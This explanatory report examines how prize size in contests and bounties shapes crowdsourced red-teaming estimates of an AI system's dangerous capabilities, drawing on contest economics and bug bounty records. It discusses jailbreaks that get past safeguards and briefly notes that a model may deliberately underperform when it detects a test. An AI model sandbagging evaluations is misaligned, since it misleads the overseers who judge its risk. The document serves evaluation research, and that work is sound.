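# How prize size affects crowdsourced estimates of an AI system's dangerous capabilities

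## What a contest result can say about a capability ceiling

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI system can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a well-defended computer network or guiding a novice through making a biological weapon. Developers usually run these evaluations in-house before they release a model. Some developers, governments and research groups also invite outsiders to test systems and pay them for what they find, through prize contests or bounties (offers of money for a stated result). How much the outsiders find may depend on how much money is offered. This matters most when they find nothing, because people tend to take the failure as evidence of a limit on what the system can do.

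*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that companies and governments base decisions about releasing models partly on evaluations. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, sets two levels of danger, High and Critical, in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help towards creating a known biological threat, and OpenAI commits not to release such a model without safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the test results. If scores on the automated tests stay below thresholds the company set in advance, the group may conclude that the model lacks the capability and recommend no further action.

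An upper-bound claim is a statement that a system's capabilities do not exceed some level. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models, includes one for AI self-improvement, where OpenAI places none of the models at High. OpenAI treats all three as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry.

A developer can also put the burden of proof the other way round. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, a model then still unreleased. It tightened security and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new controls. The wording matters here. If a developer needs only to report that it found no dangerous capability, a weak test makes release easier. If it has to rule the capability out, a weak test leaves it stuck.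 (OpenAI has since begun rewriting its rules, as eWeek reported in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), so the 2025 text may not govern its later models.)

### Elicitation and the ceiling

A model's test score depends heavily on the people using it. Getting a model to perform as well as it can is called elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists common techniques: prompting the model to plan or break a task into parts, giving it access to a command line or the internet, picking the best of many attempts, and embedding it in a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools, memory and a way to act in steps. Further training can also help.

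A system's capability ceiling on a task is the best performance anyone could get from it with the methods and resources a relevant actor could have. An evaluation measures performance at or below that ceiling, and the elicitation gap is the difference between the measured performance and what better elicitation would have reached. This gap can be large. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) cites a hacking benchmark on which a new scaffold raised the same model's single-attempt score from 5% to 71%.

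That definition depends on who the "relevant actor" is. A teenager and an intelligence agency will not get the same work out of a model, and the AI Security Institute notes that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. Evaluators therefore have to decide whose efforts they are trying to match. OpenAI aims for the high end of what it expects from attackers. The *Safety & Security Chapter* of the European Union's voluntary Code of Practice for developers, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online, similarly says that elicitation must at least match the abilities of the misusers in the scenario under study. It is harder to show that elicitation meets this standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's policy half marks on this point because the policy listed elicitation methods without any evidence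 that they matched what real attackers would try.

### Successes and null results

A completed task sets a lower bound on a system's capability, whatever the size of the prize. A team that gets a model to break into a test network for a $100 voucher has shown the same capability as a team that does it for $1 million, provided somebody checked the result. How closely the contest task resembles the real one remains an open question. Barnett and Thiergart point out that real tasks do not come from a standard test set, and that a system may do considerably better outside controlled conditions.

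A null result is a contest or bounty in which nobody achieved the target. The system may be unable to do the task, or the people who could have made it do the task may not have entered or may have given up early. Bengio and colleagues warn against treating an absence of findings as a sign of low risk, since testers often miss faults, particularly when they have limited access or resources. A null result supports a claim about the upper bound of a system's capability only if enough able people tried hard enough. Some researchers, including Barnett and Thiergart, doubt that testing can establish an upper bound at all.

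Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, offers a way to put numbers on the difference. Let q₁ be the probability that a testing procedure produces the harmful result if the system is dangerous, and q₀ the probability that it does so if the system is acceptably safe. A null result then multiplies the odds that the system is dangerous by

(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If a procedure succeeds 90% of the time against dangerous systems (q₁ = 0.9) and 10% of the time against safe ones (q₀ = 0.1), a failure reduces the odds that the system is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. If it succeeds 90% of the time against both, the multiplier is 1, so a failure does not change the odds.

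In a contest with a target that is easy to check, q₀, the chance of a false positive, is close to zero. The strength of the evidence from a null result then depends almost entirely on q₁, the chance that the contestants would have found the capability if it existed. In an invented example, an evaluator starts with a 50% probability of danger. If q₁ is 0.9, a null result lowers that probability to about 9%. If the prize drew only a handful of people for a weekend and q₁ is 0.2, it falls only to about 44%. Nobody observes q₁ directly, so an evaluator has to infer it from the contestants' effort, which depends partly on the prize.

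A reproduced success, however, multiplies the odds that the system is capable by 1/ε, according to Kaur, where ε is the procedure's false-positive probability. If ε is 1 in 100, the odds rise a hundredfold. This formula does not include effort.

Kaur also considers how often a model misbehaves, as opposed to whether it ever can, and on that question a null result is sometimes the stronger evidence. Suppose a test of 520 prompts has to distinguish a harm rate of 1% from a rate of half that. Finding no harmful outputs then carries 1.4 times as much evidence as finding a single one, because a 1% rate should have produced some. When both rates are a hundred times lower, a single harmful output carries about 26 times as much evidence as a null result. Contests for dangerous capabilities mostly resemble this second case, since one working attack is enough to do the damage. Null results are often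 too weak in published evaluations that don't involve a contest, too. In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi found that several widely cited reports of absent capabilities lacked the statistical power to support their accompanying policy claims.

A contest result can be read more modestly, as a lower bound on capability. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a developer's own evaluation as a lower bound that a third party with better tools, more computing power or different hunches can exceed, and recommends that developers publish it as one, along with the elicitation conditions. *Frontier Lag* (2026) describes a capability claim without those conditions as "really just a claim about a testing configuration". For a contest, the configuration would have to include the prize, the entrants and the hours they worked.

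### Capability claims and safeguard claims

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and often place filters around them. A jailbreak is a method of getting past these safeguards, and a universal jailbreak is a single method that gets a model to answer a whole set of questions the safeguards are meant to block. People often confuse how much effort it takes to get past the safeguards with what the model can do at its best.

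OpenAI reports on capabilities and safeguards separately. Its Capabilities Report is based on tests of a model version that almost never refuses, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. Its Safeguards Report covers how well the defences work. The EU's Code likewise requires developers to test their safeguards under attack, in addition to measuring capability.

Contests divide in the same way. In a capability contest, entrants try to get the best performance they can from AI systems, usually with whatever tools they like. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe one that their organisation, Palisade Research, held in March 2025. Teams entered AI agents in a "capture the flag" competition, in which players find strings of text hidden behind security flaws. In a safeguard bounty, the organisers fix the system and its defences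 and pay people to get through those defences.

Confusing jailbreak contests with capability contests can lead evaluators to underestimate or overestimate a model's danger. A failure to jailbreak a model is no evidence that the underlying model is harmless, since a very dangerous model might have very good filters. A successful jailbreak does not show that the model is dangerous either, because the answer it releases may be wrong or useless. And if a capability contest uses an ordinary public product with its refusals switched on, an evaluator cannot tell whether a poor score reflects a lack of ability or the refusals.

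Safeguard and capability claims also differ in how they depend on effort. A safeguard claim states the amount of effort, as in "skilled attackers failed to break this in 1,000 hours," so it stays true even if somebody succeeds in hour 1,001. A capability claim is about the most a system can do. For that claim, 1,000 hours of failure only help estimate the maximum, and a success in hour 1,001 can show that the estimate was wrong. If a small prize attracts little effort, the result therefore supports a modest safeguard claim but can lead to a false capability claim.

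### Contest formats and expected payoffs

A tournament pays by rank, so someone wins however weak the entries are. The winning score is the informative part of the result, but a low score may reflect either a limited system or little effort by the entrants. A bounty pays for each result, or only the first, that meets a stated standard, and pays nothing if none does. A threshold prize combines the two by paying the best entries only if they clear a set level. Bounties and threshold prizes can therefore end with no winner, and people may be tempted to announce a capability ceiling on the basis of that null result.

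The headline figure for any of these formats is usually the prize pool, the total money on offer. But participants have reason to care about their expected payoff, which is roughly the chance of winning multiplied by the prize, minus the cost of taking part. A $1 million pool with a thousand equally matched entrants is worth $1,000 to each before costs. In a bounty, the chance of winning also depends on whether the target is reachable at all. Someone who believes a system is unbreakable has little reason to try, however large the prize, and if enough people believe this, the null result that follows will seem to confirm it.

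Palisade's contest had a pool of $7,500. Five outside teams fielded AI agents, and Petrov and Volkov report that one team spent about 500 hours on its software and another spent 17. Both teams' agents solved 19 of the 20 challenges. If all five teams had an equal chance of winning the whole pool, each could have expected $1,500, or $3 an hour for the 500-hour team and about $88 an hour for the 17-hour team. At $3 an hour, the first team seems unlikely to have been working for the prize.

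### From reward to estimate

Prize size can affect an estimate of a system's ceiling because the reward influences who enters, how long they work, and what tools and computing time they buy. These factors influence the best result anyone achieves, which the evaluator then treats as the ceiling or close to it.

Prize money may not attract the right people. Palisade invited nine start-ups that build AI for hacking, expecting them to want the publicity. None accepted, though another start-up and several individuals volunteered without being invited. Petrov and Volkov suspect that the invited firms already had other ways to prove themselves to customers. More work also doesn't reliably produce a better result. Later testers may get more out of a model because they put in more effort, but also because they were lucky or because people had since learned more about how to use it. A model may also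 deliberately underperform when it detects a test, in which case more hours of the same kind of testing may not help.

Inferring a capability ceiling from a contest result depends on the evaluator's judgement. OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as a lower bound, because scaffolds and techniques keep improving after the test. Treating a contest's best result as a ceiling assumes that the contestants came close to what the relevant actor could do, but that actor may have a budget far larger than the prize. For example, one adversary described in the EU's Code is a non-state group of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months attacking an organisation's computer systems, with a budget of up to €1 million. The Code uses this definition for security against intruders, not misuse of a model. Still, a null result from a $7,500 contest would be weak evidence about what such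 a group could achieve, unless the contestants had put in far more than the prize was worth.

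## What the economics of contests predicts

Economists have several models of how the size of a prize affects contestants' effort. The models differ in how effort affects the chance of winning, and each predicts how effort changes as the prize grows. An evaluator can use those predictions to make a first guess at how hard contestants tried.

### Spending in a Tullock contest

The standard model goes back to the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, the money people spend to win favours such as a monopoly. Each player's chance of winning equals that player's share of everyone's effort. Corchón, in *The theory of contests*, derives the main results. Suppose a player spends x, all the players together spend S, and the prize is V. The player's expected profit is

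Vx/S − x.

One more dollar raises the chance of winning by (S − x)/S², so it pays to keep spending until V(S − x)/S² = 1. If n equal players all do this, S = nx, and each spends

x = V(n − 1)/n².

Total spending is then V(n − 1)/n. These spending levels are a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own spending. With a $15,000 prize, two players spend $3,750 each and ten players spend $1,350 each. For a fixed number of players, spending is proportional to the prize, so its elasticity (the percentage change in spending divided by the percentage change in the prize) is 1.

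A bigger prize also attracts more people. In Corchón's version with free entry, people join until the expected profit, V/n² for a prize V and n entrants, falls to what they could earn elsewhere. If that is $150, a $15,000 prize attracts ten people. A $150,000 prize attracts 31, and each of them spends about $4,700. The larger prize therefore increases both the number of entrants and the effort each one makes.

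These figures assume that every unit of effort costs the same. For a person working evenings and weekends, the fortieth hour in a week costs far more than the fourth. If the cost of effort y is cy^k, the same steps give

y = [V(n − 1)/(ckn²)]^(1/k),

so effort grows as V to the power 1/k. With k = 2, a tenfold prize multiplies effort by 3.2. With k = 5 it multiplies effort by only 1.58, but k = 5 is steep, since doubling one's effort then costs 32 times as much. Computing time bought at a fixed price is closer to k = 1, so a bigger prize may increase spending on computing more than it increases hours of thought.

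In theory, contestants' combined spending does not exceed the prize on average. Baye, Kovenock and de Vries (1993) proved in *The Solution to the Tullock Rent-Seeking Game When R > 2* that this holds in any equilibrium, even when small differences in effort matter a great deal. But a series of laboratory experiments cited in *Evolutionary equilibrium in contests* found that real people do overspend, and one found this particularly when the prize was small. Palisade's 500-hour team probably overspent too.

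Overconfidence can reduce effort as well as increase it, so it may not explain this. *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests* (2025) models players who overrate the impact of their own effort by some factor. Once that factor exceeds n − 1, where n is the number of players, more overconfidence leads to less effort, because players who think they have nearly won see little to gain from working more.

### Pay by rank and the number of prizes

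Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, start from a different picture, in which a worker's output is the sum of a chosen level μ and luck. Lazear and Rosen mostly treat μ as skill built up in advance, though the algebra is the same for effort. Two workers compete, the higher output earns W₁ and the lower earns W₂. Each worker raises μ until the marginal cost of doing so, C′(μ), satisfies

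C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) g(0),

where g(0) measures how likely the two workers' luck is to come out nearly equal. Only the gap between the prizes affects how hard people work. The level of the prizes affects whether they enter at all. A contest that pays $10,000 for first place and $9,000 for second gives entrants no more reason to work than one that pays $1,000 and nothing, although it will be far more popular.

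Luck weakens the incentive to work, because an extra hour of effort is less likely to change who wins. Luck plays a large part in an AI contest that scores each agent on a single run of a few tasks, so under this model its organisers would have to offer a bigger gap between prizes to get the same effort.

The elasticity also differs here. If cost rises as μ^k, effort grows as the prize gap to the power 1/(k − 1). With k = 2, effort is proportional to the gap, whereas in Tullock's contest it grows as the square root of the prize. Theory alone therefore can't determine the elasticity, which has to be estimated from data such as the bug bounty records in the next section.

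In 1902 the statistician Francis Galton asked how to split £100 between first and second place, and proposed a ratio of three to one. Moldovanu and Sela (2000), in *The Optimal Allocation of Prizes in Contests*, modeled a contest as an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder always wins but everyone pays their bid. Bids represent effort, and each contestant's ability is known only to them. If the cost of effort rises in proportion to effort, or more slowly, a single prize produces the most total effort. If it rises faster, several prizes may do better. In one example with three contestants and quadratic costs, the best split is about 63% to 37%.

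A second prize encourages people of middling ability, who have a decent chance of winning it, but discourages the most able, who lose less by coming second. In the 63/37 example, Moldovanu and Sela's formulas imply that a contestant of the highest possible ability puts in about a quarter less effort than for a single prize. A second prize is therefore a poor choice for an evaluator who wants to know the most a system can do, since only the top result counts. Moldovanu and Sela were maximising total effort, and they mention that many real contests aren't designed to get the best possible performance.

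They also assume that contestants are indifferent to risk, and conjecture that several prizes would work better if contestants disliked risk enough. Consistent with this, Freeman and Gelber (2010), in *Prize Structure and Information in Tournaments*, found that people solved more mazes for several graded prizes than for one large one.

### How many people to let in

In Tullock's formula, each player puts in less effort as the number of rivals grows. For this reason, Taylor (1995), in *Digging for Golden Carrots*, argued against free entry to research tournaments. Fullerton and McAfee (1999), in *Auctioning Entry into Tournaments*, concluded that the best number of competitors is two for a large class of contests. They proposed auctioning the places in a way designed to select the most qualified contestants.

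Terwiesch and Xu (2008), in *Innovation Contests, Open Innovation, and Multiagent Problem Solving*, reached the opposite conclusion for a sponsor who cares only about the best entry. Their argument is clearest for what they call trial-and-error projects, where nobody can tell how good an attempt is before making it, and where one attempt teaches nothing about the next. Every attempt is then a draw from the same distribution, and a contestant's chance of winning is their share of all the draws. That is a Tullock contest. If an attempt costs c, each of the n contestants makes V(n − 1)/(n²c) of them. For a $15,000 prize and attempts that cost $100, the numbers are:

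| Contestants | Attempts by each | Attempts in total |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.5 | 75 |
| 5 | 24 | 120 |
| 10 | 13.5 | 135 |
| 100 | 1.5 | 148.5 |

As more contestants enter, each does less, but the total keeps rising, and the sponsor doesn't care who makes the winning attempt. The first few extra contestants add most of the gain. The total can never exceed 150, which is twice what two contestants would do together.

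In projects that depend on expertise, extra entrants help because a larger crowd is more likely to include someone very good. Terwiesch and Xu found that this benefit outweighs the loss of effort per entrant only if expertise varies enough compared with the return on effort. Eliciting an AI system's capabilities probably involves both kinds of work. Trying hundreds of jailbreak prompts is close to trial and error, while building a good scaffold is more like engineering. Free entry loses its advantage if the sponsor wants a high average, but an evaluator trying to find the most a system can do needs the best result.

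### A bounty as a search

A person working on a bounty may be looking for something that does not exist, and has to decide when to give up. Suppose the bounty pays V for a success and an hour of this person's time is worth c. If p is the chance of success they see in the next hour, that hour is worth pV to them, so they should continue only while

p > c/V.

With a $15,000 bounty, an hour of work valued at $100 is worth spending only if it offers at least a 1 in 150 chance of winning. If everyone able to break the system believes the chance is 1 in 200, none of them will try, even if the true chance is 1 in 20. The null result then partly reflects their beliefs about the odds.

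Participants also become less confident that the system can be broken as their attempts fail. Suppose a participant starts out thinking there is a 1 in 2 chance that the system is breakable and that, if it is, each hour of work has a 1 in 50 chance of success. The first hour then has a 1 in 100 chance of success, which is high enough to start. After about 35 failed hours, the participant thinks the bounty system is only one-third likely to be breakable. The next hour's chance of success has fallen to the cut-off of 1 in 150, so the participant stops. With a $150,000 bounty, the cut-off is 1 in 1,500, and the same participant would continue for about 167 hours, until they thought the chance that the system was breakable was about 1 in 30.

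In Kaur's terms, the chance of finding the flaw if it exists (q₁) is about 50% with the smaller bounty and 97% with the larger. After a null result, an evaluator who shares the participant's starting beliefs should also put the probability that the flaw exists at one-third with the smaller bounty or 1 in 30 with the larger. The evaluator could calculate either figure before the bounty opened, because the prize determines where the search stops. The null result adds only that the search reached that point.

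Effort can change abruptly with prize size. A participant who initially thinks there is a 30% chance that the system can be broken might see a 1 in 167 chance of breaking it in the first hour. That person would not attempt a $15,000 bounty but would spend well over 100 hours on a $150,000 one, so no single elasticity describes their response.

The more effort rivals put in, the less reason a newcomer has to enter a contest. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* models a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for reporting security flaws, as a Tullock contest with an extra term, d, for the difficulty of the search. If total effort is S, the chance that nobody finds the flaw is d/(d + S). A newcomer's first unit of effort has a chance of about 1/(d + S) of winning, and is worth making only if that chance exceeds c/V, where c is the cost of a unit of effort and V is the prize. A well-publicised bounty may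 attract so much effort that it deters a latecomer who would have tried something new.

The model also allows for hackers who find a flaw and don't report it because using it is worth more to them than the reward. *Crowdsourcing from Hackers* gives the example of Uber, which paid $100,000 to a hacker who was extorting it, when the top reward in its public programme was $10,000. Similarly, someone who finds a jailbreak has a reason to keep quiet if using it privately is worth more to them than the bounty. The organiser could then record a null result for a system that somebody has already broken.

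### Why the best result rises slowly

Extra effort still has to turn into a better result. Suppose each attempt produces a score, and the chance that an attempt beats a score z is e^(−z/s), where s is the scale of the distribution. High scores then become rare exponentially. Among N attempts, the expected number above z is Ne^(−z/s), and this falls to one at

z = s ln N.

The best score will usually be near there. Terwiesch and Xu use an exact version for the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve whose upper tail is exponential. The best of N draws averages a + s ln N, where a is the average of a single draw and s is the distribution's scale. Doubling the number of attempts therefore adds 0.69s to the average best score, whether from 10 to 20 or from 10,000 to 20,000.

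If effort has a reward elasticity of 0.2, a tenfold prize multiplies effort by 10^0.2, or 1.58. The expected best score then rises by ln 1.58, or about 0.46 scale units, which is 2.3 percentage points on a test where one scale unit is 5 points. With an elasticity of 1, the same tenfold prize would add 2.3 scale units, or 11.5 points. Opening the contest in the table to a hundred people instead of two adds 0.68 scale units with no extra prize money, more than the tenfold prize adds at an elasticity of 0.2.

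A gain of 0.46 is small compared with the random variation in best scores. The chance that one contest's best score beats another's equals its share of their combined attempts, so the contest with the tenfold prize would come out ahead only 61% of the time. Someone comparing just one contest of each size could easily conclude that the larger prize made no difference or lowered the best score.

For a bounty, the same increase in effort raises the chance that anyone succeeds. If the smaller prize gave a 20% chance of finding an existing flaw, 1.58 times the effort would give about 30%. An evaluator who initially put the probability of danger at 50% would then lower it to 41% after a null result, compared with 44% under the smaller prize.

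Contest results may still be far below the ceiling, because the logarithm applies to the ratio of efforts and an attacker may put in a thousand times as much effort as the contestants did. That adds 6.9 scale units, or about 35 points on the same test. Two prizes of different sizes can therefore produce similar estimates that are both far too low.

The result also depends on the tail of the distribution. If scores follow a normal curve, the best score rises more slowly than the logarithm of the number of attempts. With a heavy tail, where extreme results are less rare, it rises faster. For instance, if the chance of beating z falls as 1/z², making 1.58 times as many attempts raises the typical best score by 26%, however high it already was. A few dozen contest entries provide very little information about which tail applies.

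### Where the assumptions fail for AI evaluation

In all these models, people take part for the prize. Terwiesch and Xu acknowledge that status or altruism often motivates people in open projects, but leave those motives out. In AI contests, reputation may be worth more than the money. Suppose winning brings $20,000 worth of reputation whatever the prize. Raising the prize from $1,000 to $10,000 then raises the value of winning from $21,000 to $30,000. In a Tullock contest with linear costs, effort rises by 43%, an elasticity of about 0.15, which is almost as low as if costs rose steeply with effort.

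An evaluator would want to know which explanation is right. If each extra hour of work is much harder to give than the last, people are already near the limit of the time they can spare. If reputation is the main draw, a small prize may already have attracted a lot of work, and a null result deserves more weight than the size of the prize suggests.

Curiosity reduces c. An hour of work is little burden to someone who enjoys the puzzle, so their cut-off c/V is close to zero for almost any prize, and they stop when they get bored. The experiments on pay discussed later show how far money adds to curiosity or crowds it out.

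When contestants differ in skill, a larger prize may not draw in the weaker ones. In Corchón's version of the Tullock contest with unequal players, two people for whom a unit of effort costs $1 will drive out a third for whom it costs $2 or more, however large the prize is. *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments* reports that in 755 software contests, most participants did worse when they faced more rivals, while the most skilled did better.

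A single expert can also have a large effect on the best score. If scores follow a Gumbel distribution, a person whose attempts average 3 scale units above everyone else's has the same chance of producing the top score as 20 ordinary people who each make the same number of attempts. Whether that person enters may matter more than a tenfold change in the prize. The start-ups that turned down Palisade's invitation may have employed someone like that, and counting hours would not show how their absence affected the best score.

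The best-of-n formula also assumes that attempts are independent, but contestants read the same papers, start from the same public scaffolds and copy whatever won last time. If a hundred entrants use only five methods, and the method largely decides the score, the top score is closer to the best of five draws than the best of a hundred. Since ln 5 is 1.6 and ln 100 is 4.6, using n = 100 instead of n = 5 would overstate the expected best score by about 3 scale units.

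In a bounty, shared methods limit q₁. If there is a 30% chance that the approach everyone is using would miss an existing flaw, q₁ can't exceed 70%, however many hours people work. An evaluator who starts at a 50% probability of danger then can't get below 23% from a null result alone. A larger prize can raise this limit on q₁ only if it attracts people who use different methods.

The models also assume that effort improves results smoothly, or at a steady hourly rate. Terwiesch and Xu's trial-and-error contestants learn nothing from one attempt to the next, but people working on AI systems do learn, and sometimes one of them finds a trick that changes what every later attempt can achieve, such as the new scaffold in Barnett and Thiergart's hacking example. Before such a discovery, a long run of mediocre scores looks the same as scores from a system near its limit, and a logarithm fitted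 to them would predict small gains from further work. The stopping rule fails too. If the first 50 hours go into learning how the system behaves and the chance of success rises afterwards, a contestant who considers only the next hour will quit too early. A null result from a crowd of such contestants is therefore weak evidence of what a patient team would find.

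## What bug bounty records show about reward and discovery

Software companies were paying outsiders to find flaws long before AI developers did, and some of their records show how discoveries changed when the reward changed. A bug bounty usually has a price list that offers more for more serious flaws. Large companies such as Google run their own programmes, while platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd run them for many other companies. The records include discoveries but not hours worked, so an evaluator has to infer how reward affects effort.

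### Google's 2024 reward increase

In July 2024 Google raised the rewards in its main bounty programme, which had barely changed since 2013. The top reward went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the lowest-priority products stayed about the same. In *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025), Wang, Banchio and four colleagues, all affiliated with Google, studied the effect using the company's internal records.

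Their data run from January 2023 to December 2024, covering 18 months before the increase and six after. They counted separate vulnerabilities, not reports, because several people often report the same flaw and most reports lead to no bug. That left 957 bugs from 487 researchers, the bounty programmes' term for participants. They also excluded bugs from special grants and live events, which Google often aims at its best researchers. For comparison, they used two other Google programmes whose reward amounts did not change, one for abuse of its products and one for open-source software. Those produced 367 bugs from 199 researchers.

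After the increase, the main programme received about 50 bugs a month, up from about 37 (a difference of 12.9, 95% interval 3.9 to 22.0). Wang and colleagues also fitted a straight line to the monthly counts on each side of July 2024 and looked for a jump or a change in slope. Both estimates were positive, but their p-values were about 0.09, so either could plausibly be due to chance. A sudden jump would have been surprising anyway, because a bug can take months to find.

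They then calculated elasticities from the average payment per bug, not the listed reward. For all bugs the elasticity was 0.206 (95% interval 0.088 to 0.451), so doubling the average payment would bring in about 20% more bugs. Two kinds of valuable bug had much higher elasticities: Tier 0 bugs, which are flaws in domains where an attack could have global impact, and "high merit" bugs, whose reports Google's reviewers judged exceptional.

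| Bugs | Per month before | Per month after | Rise in average payment | Elasticity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All, main programme | about 37 | about 50 | about 170% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| Tier 0 | 0.33 | 3.33 | 124% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |
| High merit | 1.50 | 5.66 | 128% | 2.16 (0.70 to 9.00) |
| All, comparison programmes | 14.88 | 16.50 | 76% | 0.14 (−0.70 to 1.80) |

The 7.24 is so large partly because percentage changes from a base near zero are always large. The earlier calculation of how much effort a tenfold prize would attract used an elasticity as an exponent. For Tier 0 bugs, that exponent is

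ln(3.33/0.33) / ln(16,626/7,417) ≈ 2.9,

where $7,417 and $16,626 are the average payments before and after. The same method gives about 1.6 for high-merit bugs and 0.3 for all bugs. At 0.3, a tenfold reward would double the number of bugs. At 2.9 it would multiply Tier 0 bugs by several hundred, which is absurd, because the programme would run out of bugs. The Tier 0 figure describes one step in price and is no guide to much larger ones.

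Even after the increase, most people earned far less than the headline reward. Rewards for the 20 Tier 0 bugs found in those six months totaled about $330,000, so at most three of the bugs can have earned their finders the full $101,010.

### Who found the extra bugs

Veterans (people who had submitted a report before the increase) found fewer bugs in total afterwards, which is normal because some people leave in any six-month period. But they found more Tier 0 and high-merit bugs than before. The higher rewards seem to have shifted their attention from easy targets to hard ones.

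Newcomers contributed much of the growth in the overall count, but the number of newcomers each month did not rise significantly, and the vast majority of newcomers never find a valid bug. Their contribution to the growth came from a small group of very productive newcomers, not just one exceptional person. This group may have been more skilled than earlier newcomers, worked harder because of the money, or moved over from other companies' programmes. Wang and colleagues had no data to separate these explanations.

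Bug bounty records suggest that bounty programmes attract two kinds of people. Incidental researchers come across a flaw while using a product and report it if the reward is worth the trouble of writing it up, so more money hardly affects them. Professionals search for flaws to earn a living and go where the pay is best. This division is a guess, since the records don't show which kind each researcher is. If it is right, an evaluator can't use the number of entrants to judge the effect of a larger prize, because the prize may attract a few strong entrants without changing the total much.

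### Reasons to doubt the Google figures

The Tier 0 result rests on 26 bugs, 6 before the reward increase and 20 after. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If bugs arrived independently and at a constant rate, the probability of 20 or more of the 26 falling in the last six months would be less than one in ten million. How much the bug rate rose is much less certain. On the same assumption of independence, the true rate could have risen anywhere from about 4-fold to about 30-fold. But the bugs may not be independent, because someone who finds one flaw in a system often finds related ones.

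Google's old price list also had no Tier 0 column. Its top column covered applications that would let an attacker take over a Google account, so the count of six depends on how well the labels on older bugs match the new tier. If reviewers used the label more readily once it carried a larger reward, part of the rise comes from the change in labelling.

In October 2024, Google also moved its Cloud products into a separate programme with similar rewards. Wang and colleagues included Cloud bugs in their main analysis, so publicity for the new programme could account for some of the later finds. When they removed all Cloud bugs, leaving 500 bugs from 266 researchers, the increase in the overall count disappeared, but the increases in Tier 0 and high-merit bugs did not. A large grant in December may have drawn top researchers away from the remaining products, which makes the lack of an overall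 increase hard to interpret. The overall elasticity of 0.206 is therefore less robust than its narrow interval suggests.

The payment data are also a problem, because average payments can rise without a change in the price list if people find more valuable bugs. In the comparison programmes, the average payment rose by 76% even though the price lists stayed the same. If payments in the main programme would also have risen by 76% without its new price list, the list accounts for a rise of only 54%. After a similar adjustment for the 11% growth in the number of bugs in the comparison programmes, the overall elasticity is about 0.4, twice the published figure. This correction is rough because the comparison programmes received only about 15 bugs a month.

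Nobody knows how many bugs there were to find. Software changes constantly, and one careless release in a sensitive product could produce several Tier 0 bugs whatever the size of the reward. Evaluators of AI systems have an advantage because they can keep the model fixed during a contest.

### Records from HackerOne and Bugcrowd

Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, estimated the elasticity of valid reports with respect to bounty size, using more than 50,000 valid reports from HackerOne's records for August 2014 to January 2020. They modelled the number of valid reports a programme receives in a month as a function of the logarithm of its bounties, the programme's age, its industry and several other factors. The coefficient on the logarithm was 0.79, so doubling the bounty adds about half a report a month. The median programme received four valid reports a month, which gives an elasticity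 of 0.79/4, or about 0.2. A version that controls for fixed differences between programmes gives 0.17. Sridhar and Ng report a range of 0.1 to 0.2.

That estimate is close to Google's overall figure, but Sridhar and Ng think it is probably too low because they could not control for severity. Severe bugs are rare and pay well, so a programme that receives a few of them will have high bounties and a low bug count, which hides some of the effect of reward. They also corrected for reverse causation in other variables in the model, but not in the bounty itself.

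HackerOne's programme managers told Sridhar and Ng that the best hackers respond more to price than beginners do, because beginners want exposure. This is the managers' impression, not a measurement, but it fits what happened at Google. Sridhar and Ng also found that older programmes receive fewer reports. A programme at the 75th percentile of age gets about 2.6 fewer a month than one at the 25th percentile, a big difference when the median is four. If a bounty has been open for years, a quiet month may only mean that people have already found the easy flaws.

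During the pandemic, far more people looked for bugs although rewards had not gone up. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) compared March to May 2020 on Bugcrowd with the same months in other years. The number of active researchers rose by 72% from 2019, probably because many had lost their jobs or were on leave. Valid reports rose by 172%, from 9,525 to 25,864, but unique flaws rose by only 23%, from 3,444 to 4,232, about the same growth as the year before. In public programmes, which are open to everyone, valid reports rose from 5,417 to 17,429, while unique flaws rose from 1,109 to 1,145.

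More than half of the submissions from people who joined in 2020 described real flaws, a higher rate than newcomers had managed in the previous three years. But somebody else had usually reported the flaw first, and Bugcrowd's programmes normally pay only for the first report. The share of valid reports that earned a reward fell from 36% to 16%, and to 7% in public programmes.

Zrahia and colleagues argue that the crowd could have found more than twice as many flaws if more companies had opened programmes. That may be true for a platform, but an AI contest usually has one target, so its organiser can't spread the extra people over new ones. The public programmes are the closer comparison, and in them the extra work mostly repeated what others had done, as expected from the earlier discussion of shared methods.

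Google's elasticity of 0.2 describes how the number of distinct flaws found changes with reward. If three times as many valid reports can contain almost the same number of distinct flaws, as the Bugcrowd figures suggest, Google's 35% rise in distinct flaws could reflect a much larger rise in effort. An evaluator who uses 0.2 as the elasticity of effort may underestimate how much harder people work for a bigger prize.

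### Why the best finds can respond when the total does not

A hypothetical researcher can find an easy bug in 10 hours for a $500 reward, or $50 an hour. A hard bug takes 200 hours on average and pays $7,500, or $37.50 an hour, so the researcher looks for easy bugs and finds 20 in 200 hours. If the reward for a hard bug rises to $16,500, or $82.50 an hour, the researcher switches to hard bugs and finds one in the next 200 hours. The number of bugs found falls by 95%, but the company learns about a flaw it would not otherwise have heard of.

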